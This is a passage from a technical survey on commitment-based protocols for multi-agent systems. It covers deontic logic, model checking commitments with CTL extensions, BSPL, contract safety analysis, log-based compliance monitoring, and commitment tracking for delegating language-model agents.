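*Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) describes a deadlock like the one between the children with the airplane and the bike. A merchant commits to delivering if the customer pays, the customer commits to paying if the merchant delivers, and each waits for the other. Contractual implication would resolve the deadlock, but a commitment records only what its debtor owes once its antecedent holds.

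The customer can break the deadlock by making a stronger commitment. It could commit to paying once the merchant commits to delivering, but then it owes the money even if the merchant never delivers. If it commits to paying unconditionally, it takes on the same risk without getting a promise in return.

Yolum and Singh propose that agents start with weak commitments and strengthen them step by step, as in the monotonic concession protocol. An agent can stop if the other does not strengthen its commitments in return. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe a related pattern in which the customer pays a deposit, the merchant delivers, and the customer pays the rest.

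Suppose the price is $10, the goods are worth $11 to the customer, and supplying them costs the merchant $9. With a deposit of $4, the customer loses $4 if the merchant disappears after receiving the deposit, instead of the $10 it would lose if it had paid in full first. If the customer disappears after the delivery, the merchant loses $5, instead of the $9 it would lose without a deposit. But after the delivery the customer still saves $6 by not paying the rest, so the deposit does not remove the incentive to defect.

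### Duties that arise from broken duties

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, offers an older way to write down what agents have to do. In its standard form, "p ought to be the case" is true if p holds in every ideal situation, meaning one in which everybody does what they should. This causes trouble with penalties. Consider four statements:

1. The merchant ought to ship on time.
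2. It ought to be that if the merchant ships on time, it pays no penalty.
3. If the merchant does not ship on time, it ought to pay a penalty.
4. The merchant does not ship on time.

The first two statements imply that the merchant ought to pay no penalty, and the last two imply that it ought to pay one. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, although a contract could reasonably contain the first three statements and the fourth could easily come true. Roderick Chisholm published an example of this form in 1963. Logicians call a duty like the one in statement 3 a contrary-to-duty obligation. The logic fails because the merchant ships on time in every ideal situation, so those situations contain no information about what it should do after a breach.

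Formal contract languages, which express contracts in a form that programs can analyze, can make a second duty apply when an agent breaches the first. In CL, by Cristian Prisacariu and Gerardo Schneider, a designer can attach to each obligation a clause that takes effect if someone breaks that obligation. Guido Governatori's Formal Contract Language uses chains of duties, in which each duty after the first applies only if an agent breaches the one before it. An agent that breaks the first duty but performs the second has still complied with the contract, though not in the ideal way.

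Cupid uses the violation of one commitment as the event that detaches another. Chopra and Singh give an example in which a merchant that fails to ship must refund 110% of the payment within nine days. For the purchase above, this becomes:

```
commitment Compensation Merchant to Customer
create quote
detach violated(Purchase)
discharge refund[, violated(Purchase) + 9]
where refund amount = 1.1 * payment
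```

Suppose the customer in order 3 paid $100. The merchant violates Purchase at time 11, so it has to refund $110 before time 20. If it does so at time 15, Compensation is satisfied and Purchase remains violated. These outcomes are consistent because both commitments depend on what actually happens. For order 1, the merchant ships on time, so Compensation is never detached.

But the merchant in order 3 did ship at 12, so the customer ends up with both the goods and $110. The clause treats a shipment one unit late the same as one that never comes. To set a moderate penalty for lateness, a designer has to write separate commitments, such as a $10 refund for a late shipment and a $110 refund if nothing arrives by time 20.

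### What commitments express well and badly

Singh objects to traditional deontic logic mainly because its obligations have no creditor. "The merchant ought to ship" does not specify who may complain, excuse the merchant, or sell the claim to somebody else. A commitment identifies these agents, which makes it better suited to trade. Some logicians had already studied directed obligations, which one agent owes to another, and Singh accepts that an active commitment corresponds to one. But an agent acquires a commitment through its own messages, whereas a legislator can impose an obligation on somebody who never agreed to it.

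Singh's 1999 ontology represents general duties as commitments that the debtor owes to the whole group and cannot cancel, and prohibitions as commitments that something will not happen. Legal powers, such as a landlord's right to end a lease by giving notice, are more awkward to represent. In the ontology, the landlord has this power if the group is committed to ending the lease at the landlord's request, so the definition works only if there is a group that can act.

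Some commitment models also handle partial performance poorly. Cupid cannot represent a partial violation, so a merchant that ships nine boxes out of ten may be in the same state as one that ships none. Early commitment models had difficulty with installments because they treated a payment as a statement that was either true or false. Meneguzzi and colleagues add arithmetic, so that payments of $6 and $4 together satisfy a commitment to pay $10.

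If an agent cannot keep all its commitments, the basic model does not help it decide which to break. Singh suggests that designers may need to give commitments different strengths. Commitments also cannot be used to predict behavior, because Ben gains as much by defecting whether or not his debt is recorded. The record only makes his breach easier to identify, and it may not do even that if delayed messages leave the agents with different records.

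### Building agents around commitments

Handwritten code for tracking all these states quickly becomes complicated. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) presents software that automates much of the tracking. The designer writes the commitments in Cupid and a separate protocol that limits which messages make sense. Azorus uses both to generate code that an agent uses to determine which messages it may send and what state each commitment is in. The programmer then writes rules for how the agent should act, using a programming language called Jason.

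One example involves a buyer, a seller and a bank, which exchange six kinds of message: offers, acceptances, payment instructions, transfers, shipments and refunds. The protocol imposes few restrictions. For instance, the seller may ship at any time after making an offer, but it cannot both ship and refund the same order. The interaction can proceed in 658 ways, counting each sequence of sending and receiving messages separately. A programmer who tried to handle each one individually would probably miss some.

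With Azorus, the seller needs only a few rules. When the buyer's payment detaches a commitment and the item is in stock, the seller ships it. When the seller violates a commitment, it sends a refund. The seller can also look ahead, for example by searching for commitments it will violate within the next 10 seconds unless it ships.

Chopra and colleagues show what can go wrong if an agent has only one of these two kinds of support. A seller that follows the protocol but does not track commitments might ship whenever a payment arrives, even after the offer has expired, while one that tracks commitments but has no protocol might send both a shipment and a refund. Neither kind of support prevents the deadlock over who moves first. Chopra and colleagues do not regard this as a software fault, since agents are free not to act. They suggest that a buyer might pay first if it trusts the seller or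 the sum is small.

Their evaluation consists of such examples. They did not measure whether programmers make fewer mistakes with Azorus or how it performs with thousands of orders. Three of the researchers, Chopra, Christie and Singh, have since developed another programming model, described in *Peach* (2026). It hides more coordination details from the programmer and works whether agents send each other messages or share memory.

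Azorus also cannot supply a commitment that the designer forgot. In the example, the seller owes a refund only if it violates its offer. If the bank's transfer arrives after the deadline, the offer has expired and the seller has violated nothing. The seller can then keep the buyer's money without shipping the goods and still comply with every commitment in the specification.

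## Verifying protocols and contracts before the agents run

In the Azorus example, a seller could keep a late payment, ship nothing and still comply with every commitment. A designer can find such a gap before any agent trades, because the protocol and the contract can be inspected. The agents usually can't be, since different firms build them and keep the code private. Even with the code, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will honor its contracts with every possible partner. Designers therefore mostly check what can happen if the agents make only the moves that the rules describe.

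### Searching every run of a small purchase

Model checking, the automatic search for a run that breaks a stated property, starts from a list of states and the moves between them. Suppose a buyer and a seller follow this protocol:

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The buyer has asked for a price | 1 |
| 1 | The seller has made an offer | 0, 2 or 6 |
| 2 | The buyer has accepted and owes one payment | 3 or 4 |
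| 3 | The buyer has paid everything it owes | 3 or 5 |
| 4 | The seller has sent a second invoice, so the buyer owes two payments | 3 |
| 5 | The seller has delivered | None |
| 6 | The buyer has declined the offer | None |

In state 1, the buyer can accept, decline, or ask for a better price, which leads back to state 0. In state 3, the seller can deliver or wait another day.

Designers write properties in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In computation tree logic (CTL), each operator is a pair of letters. The first letter is either A, meaning "on every possible continuation", or E, meaning "on at least one". In the second position, G means "in every state from now on", F means "in some state, now or later", and X means "in the next state". So *EF delivered* means delivery is still possible, and *AF delivered* means it is certain to happen.

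| Property | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every accepted offer can still be fulfilled | AG(accepted → EF delivered) | Holds |
| The buyer never owes the payment twice | AG ¬owes_twice | Fails in the run 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| The negotiation ends | AF(accepted ∨ declined) | Fails in the run 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

A model checker works backward to find the states from which delivery is still possible. It starts with a set containing only state 5 and repeatedly adds every state with a move into the set: first state 3, then 2 and 4, then 1, then 0. The buyer has accepted in states 2 to 5, which are all in the set, so every accepted offer can still be fulfilled.

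To check that the negotiation ends, the program starts with the set of states 2 to 6, where the buyer has accepted or declined. It now adds a state only if all of that state's moves lead into the set. State 1 has a move to state 0, and state 0 leads only to state 1, so the program can add neither, which means the agents could haggle forever.

The failing runs are counterexamples that help the designer find a fix. In the run 0, 1, 2, 4, the buyer asks for a price, gets an offer and accepts it, and then the seller sends a second invoice. The designer could make the second invoice a reminder of the existing debt. To end the haggling, the designer could allow at most three price requests. The model would then need three copies of states 0 and 1, and this change alone would increase it from 7 states to 11.

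Replacing EF with AF in the property about accepted offers would require that the seller always delivers in the end. The new property fails because the seller can stay in state 3 forever without delivering.

### Two agents arguing over resources

*Modeling & Verification of a Multi-Agent Argumentation System using NuSMV* (D'Souza, Rao and colleagues, 2018) applies NuSMV, a widely used model checker, to two agents that negotiate over five resources. The first agent makes an offer for a resource it wants. The second can accept, refuse or challenge the offer, and the first answers a challenge with an argument. If the second accepts, they exchange the resource for a payment.

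The researchers wrote each property as the opposite of what they wanted, and NuSMV refuted all three:

- After an offer, the other agent does not accept, refuse or challenge it. In the counterexample, it challenges the offer.
- After an acceptance, the resource does not move. In the counterexample, it moves to the offering agent for a price of 3.
- After the negotiation is complete, the agents go on challenging and arguing. In the counterexample, both stop.

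Each counterexample proves that at least one run goes as intended, but not that every run does. In the purchase above, "the seller never delivers after an acceptance" is also false, yet the seller can wait forever. To establish that every offer gets an answer, the researchers would have had to check

AG(offer → AF(accept ∨ refuse ∨ challenge)).

Instead, they checked the formula with a "not" after AF. That formula fails only if there is a run in which, from some point on, the other agent accepts, refuses or challenges in every state. In such a run, the agent never reaches its stop state, so the counterexample may actually show an argument that never ends. The protocol forbids agents from repeating a proposal, which should prevent this, but the published pseudocode for the two agents omits that rule.

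### Adding commitments to the logic

CTL has no symbol for a commitment, so researchers first represented commitments as ordinary variables, such as "owes_goods = true", and translated them into a model checker's input language without proving the translation correct. Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012), in *Communicative Commitments*, object that such variables do not capture what a commitment means. If a programmer sets "owes_goods" at the wrong moment, the model checker will use the wrong value without warning.

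*On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time* (El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, 2011) instead added a commitment operator to CTL. The paper showed how to translate model checking for the resulting logic, CTLC, into model checking for a logic of knowledge. A revised version, CTLC+, appeared in *Reducing model checking commitments for agent communication to model checking ARCTL* (El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, 2012).

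In CTLC+, C(i→j) φ means that agent i is committed to agent j that φ holds, and Fu(C(i→j) φ) means that i has fulfilled this commitment. Each agent has its own variables, and two agents can communicate if they share a variable, which acts as a channel. Whether i is committed in a state s depends on every state s′ that meets these conditions:

- Agent i is in the same condition as in s.
- Agent j's copy of each shared variable now has the value that i's copy has.
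- Agent j's other variables have not changed.

The commitment holds in a state s if φ is true in every state that could result from s when i's message reaches j. It is fulfilled in a state s′ if s′ could result in this way from a state where the commitment held.

The choice of φ affects when a commitment counts as fulfilled. El Menshawy and colleagues suggest writing a promise to send goods within k days as C(i→j) EF≤k sendGoods. But EF requires only that sending the goods in time is still possible, so this commitment can count as fulfilled before the goods are sent. Their case studies avoid this problem by using delivery itself as the content.

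The logic can also distinguish two kinds of violation. Writing C for the commitment, a weak violation is possible if

EF(C ∧ EG ¬Fu(C)),

meaning that the commitment can arise and then remain unfulfilled forever on at least one continuation. A strong violation is possible if

EF(C ∧ AG ¬Fu(C)),

meaning that it can arise and then remain unfulfilled on every continuation. A seller that can keep waiting makes a weak violation possible. If the seller promises a painting that has already burned, the violation is strong.

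To check these formulas with existing software, the researchers turn the links between s and s′ into labeled moves. For the model checker CWB-NC, ordinary moves get one label, here called "step". Each link from s to s′ becomes a "message" move, and the reverse link becomes a "back" move. A commitment to φ means that φ is true after every "message" move between the two agents. It is fulfilled if some "back" move leads to a state where the commitment holds. The researchers prove that this translation never changes whether a formula is true. They also provide a translation for an extended version of NuSMV.

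Adding commitments does not make model checking harder in the worst case. Bentahar and colleagues prove that if the model lists every state, the problem is P-complete, as it is for CTL, so a program can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. But designers usually describe each agent separately and let the software combine them. Five independent copies of the seven-state purchase have 7⁵ = 16,807 combined states, and ten have more than 282 million, a growth known as state explosion. When complexity is measured in the size of the separate descriptions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, again as for CTL.

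El Menshawy and colleagues tested their method on NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap digital goods such as journal articles. The customer requests a quote, accepts it and pays, and the merchant delivers the goods and sends a receipt. They verified that the merchant can fulfill its commitment to deliver, and that a customer never pays without the merchant at some point committing to deliver. As they added agents, the number of reachable states and the running time grew exponentially, while memory use grew polynomially. The Contract Net had far fewer reachable states than NetBill and took less time to check.

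CTLC+ leaves out a commitment's antecedent, or condition, so it treats every commitment as if its condition had already been met. *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Conditional Commitments* (El Kholy, El Menshawy and colleagues, 2015) addresses this gap. *Model checking agent-based communities against uncertain group commitments and knowledge* (2021) adds probabilities and group commitments, and translates the problem for PRISM, a model checker that can calculate how likely an outcome is.

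### Checking whether a contract is safe to sign

A protocol can have all the properties its designer wanted and still be a bad deal for one of the parties. *Generating Correct Protocols from Contracts* (Narendra, 2008) points out that businesses usually analyze contracts by hand, which cannot guarantee that a party will not lose money. Desai, Narendra and Singh (2008) represent a contract as a set of commitments and present algorithms for checking it. They call a contract safe for a party if taking part would leave that party no worse off than staying out, and beneficial if it would leave the party better off.

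In the earlier purchase, the goods cost the merchant $9, are worth $11 to the customer and sell for $10. If the customer pays on time and the merchant fails to ship, the merchant owes a 110% refund.

| Outcome | Customer's gain | Merchant's gain | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer does not buy | $0 | $0 | None |
| The customer pays on time and the merchant ships | $1 | $1 | None |
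| The customer pays on time, and the merchant refunds $11 instead of shipping | $1 | −$1 | The promise to ship |
| The customer pays late and the merchant keeps the money | −$10 | $10 | None |

This contract is not safe for the customer, who can lose $10 even if nobody breaks a commitment. Adding a commitment to return late payments would change the last row to $0 for both parties. The merchant can lose $1, but only if it fails to ship.

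Whether a contract counts as safe also depends on which breaches the analysis includes. If the merchant might refuse to pay the refund too, the customer can still lose $10. Desai and colleagues propose constraints on how cooperative agents should value the states of a commitment, and show that these constraints promote cooperation. A merchant that cares only about money may not satisfy them.

The parties also need to know whether they can meet all the terms together. A model checker can search for a run in which every commitment is satisfied, and if there is none, the terms conflict. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) gives the example of a railway that requires passengers to punch their tickets before boarding. A passenger who has promised to travel first and punch the ticket on arrival cannot keep that promise without breaking the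 railway's rule.

Even when terms are compatible, a party may lack the control to meet them. Marengo and colleagues call a commitment safe if its debtor has enough control to fulfill it, through its own actions and what others have committed to do for it. By this definition, a merchant with no stock can safely promise delivery within five days only if a supplier has promised to deliver to it sooner.

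Chopra, Oren and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing Contract Robustness through a Model of Commitments*, apply similar checks to a contract under which the company ASE assembles and tests computer chips for Motorola in Korea. They consider a contract robust for a party if fulfilling the commitments owed to that party guarantees all its goals. For instance, if Motorola needs working chips, the contract must include a quality requirement as well as a commitment to ship chips. They also check for conflicting demands and for commitments that apply when something goes wrong, such as providing an alternative service after a breach. An analyst still has to identify the parties' goals and translate the contract's text into commitments, and any mistake at this stage carries over into the checks.

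### Protocols built from information

The purchase protocol at the start of this section lists the order of events as if somebody could see both agents at once. In practice, messages can cross on the way, and neither agent knows what the other has just sent. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, compare ways of dealing with this problem. One is Singh's Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), in which a designer specifies what information each message needs and what it produces, instead of the order of messages. A purchase then looks like this:

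| Message | Sender | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | Nothing | ID, item |
| Offer | Seller | ID, item | price |
| Accept | Buyer | ID, item, price | decision, address |
| Reject | Buyer | ID, item, price | decision, OK |
| Deliver | Seller | ID, item, address | dropOff |
| Payment | Buyer | ID, price, dropOff | OK |

The sequence of messages follows from the information each one needs. The seller cannot make an offer until it knows the item, and it cannot deliver until it knows the address. The ID is the key, so each order can have only one value for every other piece of information. The buyer therefore cannot both accept and reject an offer, because both messages produce a decision. It also cannot make two different payments for one order, because each would produce its own value for OK. An agent can tell which messages it may send just from those it has already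 sent and received, even if messages arrive out of order.

A designer can check such a protocol for safety and liveness. Safety means that no run can give the same piece of information two different values. Suppose the designer adds a Cancel message from the buyer, and both Cancel and Deliver set the value of "outcome". The buyer could cancel while the seller's Deliver message is still on its way, and the order would have two outcomes even though neither agent knowingly broke a rule. Accept and Reject cannot conflict because only the buyer can send them, and it knows which one it has already sent.

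Liveness means that the agents can always complete an order they have started. Suppose a cautious seller changes Deliver so that it also needs OK, the proof of payment. Payment needs dropOff, which only Deliver produces, and after an acceptance only Payment produces OK. Neither agent can send its message first, so they deadlock and the purchase can never finish. The designer can detect this from the table alone. But passing this check does not guarantee that a particular order will finish, because an agent may choose not to send a message or the network may lose it.

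Chopra and colleagues also describe a more flexible purchase in which the buyer may pay and the seller may ship in either order, or both at the same time. Three of the languages they compare, Scribble, Trace-C and Trace-F, cannot implement it because the agents would have to agree on who goes first but have no message for doing so. A fourth, HAPN, allows either order but not both at the same time. BSPL allows all three cases because Payment and Shipment each need only the information in the request. One of the evaluators designed BSPL. They also chose their criteria for systems without central control, so their results may not apply to a marketplace that routes all messages through one server.

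BSPL does not define the commitments that messages create for the agents. The table does not specify whether a buyer owes the money after accepting, so a designer has to add that commitment and check it separately.

### Why a verified system can still fail

Model checkers can handle more states by storing them as compact formulas instead of a list. El Menshawy and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces state explosion but doesn't eliminate it. Designers can also check a smaller version of the protocol, with two buyers instead of two hundred, but they then need a separate argument that adding buyers introduces no new problems.

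A formula may also fail to rule out a bad outcome. For NetBill with five customers, El Menshawy and colleagues wrote a formula that rules out the case where all five pay and the merchant never commits to deliver to any of them. The formula still allows the merchant to take all five payments and commit to deliver to only one customer. A separate formula for each customer would rule this out.

A language model has far too many possible internal states to search in this way, but a designer can still check the rules it operates under. For example, by checking a small formal model, the designer would find that Albayaydh and Zhao's limit on the agents' combined claims can block an ordinary opening offer if enforced literally. The designer could then fix the rule before paying for any trials.

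Agents may also break rules that cannot be broken in the model. If a designer makes payment a precondition for shipping, no run in the model contains an unpaid shipment, although a real seller could send one. Marengo and colleagues prefer to write such rules as constraints that separate legal runs from illegal ones, so that the model includes agents that break them and risk a penalty. A designer can then check whether every breach leads to a remedy. The NetBill model includes merchants that take a payment and fail to deliver, but these merchants always send a refund later, whereas a real merchant could keep the money.

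## Monitoring whether agents comply

Real agents can do things that a verified model leaves out, so the parties also need a monitor. A monitor is a program that reads a log of events, determines which commitments are in force after each event, and raises an alarm when an agent breaks one.

### Deriving commitments from a log

A monitor can use the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. The designer lists the facts that can change over time and specifies which events start or stop each fact. A fact then holds from the event that starts it until an event stops it:

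HoldsAt(f, t) if Happens(e, s) ∧ s < t ∧ Initiates(e, f, s) ∧ ¬Clipped(s, f, t).

Here f is a fact, e is an event, and s and t are times. Clipped(s, f, t) means that some event between s and t stopped f.

Take Ben's promise to deliver the guitar and 3 by Friday if Ana delivers the bicycle on Monday. Leaving out the expiry of his offer, the monitor needs four rules:

- Ben's promise starts "offered".
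- If "offered" holds, Ana's delivery stops it and starts "owing".
- Ben's delivery stops "owing".
- If "owing" holds when Friday ends, the end of Friday starts "violated".

Suppose Ben promises on Sunday and delivers a day late.

| Time | Event | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Sunday) | Ben makes the promise | Offered |
| 1 (Monday) | Ana delivers the bicycle | Owing |
| 5 (end of Friday) | The deadline passes | Owing, violated |
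| 6 (Saturday) | Ben delivers the guitar and 3 | Violated |

At time 5, the monitor checks whether "owing" holds. It does, because Ana's delivery started it at time 1 and the log contains no event between 1 and 5 that stopped it. The deadline therefore starts "violated", and the monitor raises the alarm. Ben's delivery on Saturday ends the debt but not the violation, because no rule stops "violated". If he had delivered on Thursday, "owing" would have stopped at time 4 and the deadline would have had no effect.

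The monitor concludes ¬Clipped if it searches the log for a stopping event and finds none. This treats any event missing from the log as not having happened, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. If Ben delivers on Thursday but the courier doesn't report it until Saturday, the monitor raises a false alarm on Friday night and has to withdraw it later.

Fornara and Colombetti, in *Representation and Monitoring of Commitments and Norms using OWL*, limit this risk. OWL is a standard language for describing data on the web, and programs that reason in it normally treat a missing fact as unknown, not false. In each cycle, their monitor records that a unit of time has passed, adds the actions agents have taken since the last cycle, and derives what follows. It then makes the closed-world assumption (that missing facts are false) only for kinds of facts that never stop being true and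 about which it has complete information up to the present. If this information is complete, the monitor never has to withdraw a conclusion. Fornara and Colombetti report that this design is significantly faster than their earlier one based on the event calculus.

### Promises that a log can settle

In Fornara and Colombetti's model, the content of a commitment can be true, false or undefined. "Ben pays by the end of the month" is undefined at first. It becomes true if he pays in time and false if the month ends without a payment. Some promises can stay undefined forever because, whatever the log contains, a later event could still change the answer.

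| Promise | Can a finite log prove that Ben kept it? | Can a finite log prove that he broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben delivers the guitar by Friday | Yes | Yes |
| Ben delivers the guitar at some point | Yes | No |
| Ben never lends the bicycle to anyone | No | Yes |
| Ben eventually answers every question Ana ever asks | No | No |

The second promise has no deadline, so Ben can never violate it, like the merchant that gave no latest shipping date. In the last row, Ana could always ask another question, and Ben could always answer the previous one later. The designer can fix this by adding time limits. If Ben must answer within a day, a question left unanswered for longer than that proves a breach. If he promises not to lend the bicycle before June, a monitor can confirm in June that he kept the promise.

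### What the monitor has to observe

Even a promise with a deadline is impossible to monitor if the relevant events never reach the log. To check Ben's promise, the log must include the promise, both deliveries, the passing of the deadline, and any cancellation or release. If Ana tells Ben on the phone to keep the guitar, a monitor that reads only their written messages will raise a false alarm on Friday.

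The monitor also needs rules that connect raw events to the terms of the agreement, such as a rule that a bank transfer of the right amount to the right account counts as payment. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes orders for which the buyer owes payment only after inspecting and accepting the goods. For these orders, a monitor that records only when goods arrive cannot determine whether payment is late. The program that checked messages in Albayaydh and Zhao's trial had even less information, since it read the agents' offers and acceptances but had no record of deliveries.

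### When messages cross

A marketplace that routes every message through one server can keep a single log. When agents write to each other directly, each has a log of only the messages it has sent or received. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, show how these logs can lead two honest agents to different conclusions.

In their example, a bookseller called Bookie offers Alice a book for $12. Bookie gets no reply and repeats the offer just as Alice sends a rejection.

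| Step | Bookie's log | Alice's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the offer | Receives the offer |
| 2 | Sends the offer again | Sends a rejection |
| 3 | Receives the rejection | Receives the offer again |
| Apparent result | Alice has turned the offer down | The offer is open |

If Alice now changes her mind and pays $12, she will expect a book that Bookie does not think it owes her.

Chopra and Singh call two agents aligned if the debtor recognizes every commitment that the creditor believes in. The debtor may also believe it owes something the creditor does not expect, since this causes no harm. They compare the agents' beliefs only when no messages are in transit and neither agent has a required notice left to send. Otherwise, any two agents would count as misaligned whenever a message was in transit.

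Chopra and Singh's agents follow five rules to keep the logs consistent. Chopra and Singh reject making every change wait for an acknowledgment, because a debtor would then need the creditor's approval to cancel. Under the rules, one commitment is stronger than another if it promises at least as much and asks for no more in return.

- An offer has no effect if the same commitment or a stronger one has existed before.
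- A rejection or cancellation removes the commitment and all weaker ones, unless a strictly stronger one is in force.
- After a rejection or cancellation, both agents treat the commitment as having existed, even if the offer itself arrives later.
- A creditor that learns that a commitment's condition has been met tells the debtor, and a debtor that learns that the promised result has come about tells the creditor.
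- The agents agree in advance whether a payment or a cancellation takes priority if the two cross.

Under the first rule, Alice ignores the repeated offer, so both agents conclude there is no offer. To try again, Bookie can improve the offer, for example to two books for $12, or make a new one with a different order number.

The last rule matters if Bookie cancels while Alice's $12 is on its way. If payment takes priority, Bookie has to commit itself to the book again when the money arrives. If cancellation takes priority, Alice has to release Bookie when she receives the cancellation. Releasing Bookie does not return her $12, so the designer should add a commitment to refund it.

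Chopra and Singh prove that agents following these rules are always aligned, as long as the network does not lose or invent messages and delivers messages from one agent to another in the order sent. The theorem does not cover cheating. If payment takes priority, Alice can read the cancellation, pay anyway and claim that the messages crossed, and Bookie cannot disprove this from its own log.

### Noticing abandonment before the deadline

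An alarm on Friday night may come too late for Ana to find another guitar. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) therefore describes a monitor that looks for signs of abandonment while the debtor still has time to perform. The monitor is given the starting situation, the promised result and the effects of every possible action, and it observes everything the debtor does.

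Before the debtor starts, the monitor computes landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves the result. If a plane has to carry a box to another city, for example, the box must at some point be at the airport. After each action, the monitor also makes a quick estimate of how many steps remain. It flags the action as wasted if both of these conditions hold:

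- The estimated number of remaining steps has gone up.
- The action neither makes use of a landmark that already holds nor achieves one that is a single step away.

The monitor reports abandonment if the fraction of actions flagged so far exceeds θ, the creditor's tolerance, or if it detects that the promised result has become impossible.

In one example, a plane has to take two boxes to different airports. It loads both, flies to a third airport and back for no reason, and then delivers them. Two of its nine actions are wasted. With a tolerance of 30%, the limit is 2.7 wasted actions, so the monitor reports nothing. In another example, the tolerance is zero and a truck makes two detours. The monitor reports that the truck has abandoned its delivery, although its next move takes it to the right place. A strict creditor might therefore replace a debtor that was about to perform.

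Pereira and colleagues tested the method on eight standard planning problems, such as delivering parcels and scheduling satellites, using action sequences generated by planning programs. They report results for tolerances of 0%, 5% and 10%, although they describe the test cases as using 0%, 10% and 30%. In six of the eight problems, the monitor raised no false alarms, and in three of those it also caught every abandonment. It did worst on satellite scheduling and a puzzle about pushing boxes, where it caught only 60% of abandonments at the two higher tolerances. There were only ten cases for each problem and tolerance, so each percentage probably rests on about five abandonments, and a single case would change it by 20 points.

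The method also has a gap that these tests would not reveal. The monitor flags an action only if the estimated distance to the goal increases, so a debtor that does nothing, such as Ben sitting at home with the guitar all week, never triggers this alarm. The monitor also has to observe every action, which is realistic for a truck with a tracking device but not for a firm that keeps its operations private.

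### Evidence before discharge

When language-model agents work as a team, one often delegates part of its task to another, which may delegate part of that to a third. If a tool fails along the chain, it can be unclear who should notice and respond. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) attach a commitment to every delegation. Each commitment can be in one of nine states: requested, agreed, detached, executing, discharged, violated, canceled, released or expired.

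An agent has no obligation to do delegated work until it agrees to. When it finishes, it submits the result with evidence, and the delegating agent checks both against a completion criterion they agreed on earlier. The commitment counts as discharged only after this check. If the evidence is insufficient, the agent doing the work may have to do more, but this alone does not count as a violation. The delegating agent also has to watch for failures and find a replacement if necessary. It still owes its own result to whoever gave it the larger task.

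Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of sixteen agents on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office-type and other practical tasks in which some tools fail on purpose. They divided the tools among the agents so none could finish a task alone. With GPT-5.4, teams using the mechanism scored 72.8 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten other ways of organizing the team. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. The GPT-5.4 agents reported every tool failure and changed course after 99% of them, but this solved the problem only 67% of the time.

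The GPT-5.4 teams' score fell to 56.6 without the commitment states, so tracking them seems to help. The researchers did not remove the evidence check alone, so its own contribution is unknown. Because the agents were all working toward the same goal, the experiment tests whether they notice honest failures, not whether they would catch a contractor that fabricates its evidence.

### Carrying obligations through an amendment

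Firms often change an agreement while carrying it out, and an obligation can get lost. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a supplier promises 90 units at 10 each, a logistics firm promises to transport them, and the buyer promises to pay after accepting the goods. A road closure delays the delivery. The firms' agents negotiate a new date, but their draft covers only delivery and transport and omits the payment, which is not due yet. If the new version replaced the old one, it would be unclear whether the buyer still had to pay.

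Wang and colleagues propose software that keeps a ledger of all the obligations under a contract. An amendment has to specify whether the firms carry each open obligation forward unchanged, excuse it, waive it, or record it as performed or breached. The software takes the list of open obligations, including conditional ones such as payment, from the ledger, so no agent can drop an obligation by leaving it out of a draft. Every firm whose approval the amendment requires then has to confirm exactly the same text. Until they all do, the old version remains in force.

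The software applies similar checks to evidence, which agents cannot create themselves. An agent can only refer to deliveries registered by a delivery system and payments registered by a payment system. The software rejects evidence that has no registered source or that belongs to a different contract. This prevents a kind of double spending, in which a supplier uses one delivery to satisfy two buyers. But a quality report on 20 units may legitimately support one contract for 8 of them and another for 12. Wang and colleagues suggest separate certificates for such cases but have not yet tested them.

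In simulated cases chosen to test how open obligations were handled, the outcome was correct 74% of the time when the software took the list of obligations from the ledger and 32% when it did not. The improvement is large, but the cases were designed to cause the error that the ledger prevents, and about a quarter of the outcomes were still wrong. Other comparisons were less favorable, and one went against the ledger for reasons that Wang and colleagues could not determine. They also report a test in which agents for three firms took a contract from negotiation to closure.

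### Shared records and payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides payment mandates, which record what an agent may buy on its owner's behalf, and procedures for verifying them. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, point out that a valid mandate does not show whether the seller has reserved the goods, or whether a compliance check on an earlier offer also covers the final one.

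Their system, Talea, is designed to connect these pieces of evidence. Each message is a signed record, and an acceptance identifies the exact version of the offer it answers. In their example, an airline needs rooms for stranded passengers, and a hotel offers 120 of them for 72,000 dirhams. The airline's gateway, a program that controls what its agents may sign, checks the agent's authority and sets the money aside before it sends an acceptance. The hotel's gateway then checks the acceptance and either allocates the rooms and confirms, or closes the offer, but it can never do both.

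If no answer arrives by the deadline, the airline has to keep the money in reserve, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation that is still on its way. Suppose the airline has a budget of 200,000 and has accepted offers from three hotels for 72,000, 58,000 and 52,000. If it released the 72,000 at the deadline, it could spend the 90,000 then available on other rooms, and a late confirmation from the first hotel would bring its total obligations to 272,000. However, under the safe rule, a lost message can tie up the money indefinitely.

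Eberhardt and Habiba checked a small model of two deals, with up to 576 reachable states, and found no violation of the budget and inventory rules. When they let the airline release money at the deadline, the model reached a state in which a confirmed booking had no money behind it. So far, they have built only the part of Talea that carries and records conversations, and only in a test environment. The gateways that would enforce the commercial rules are designed but not yet built.

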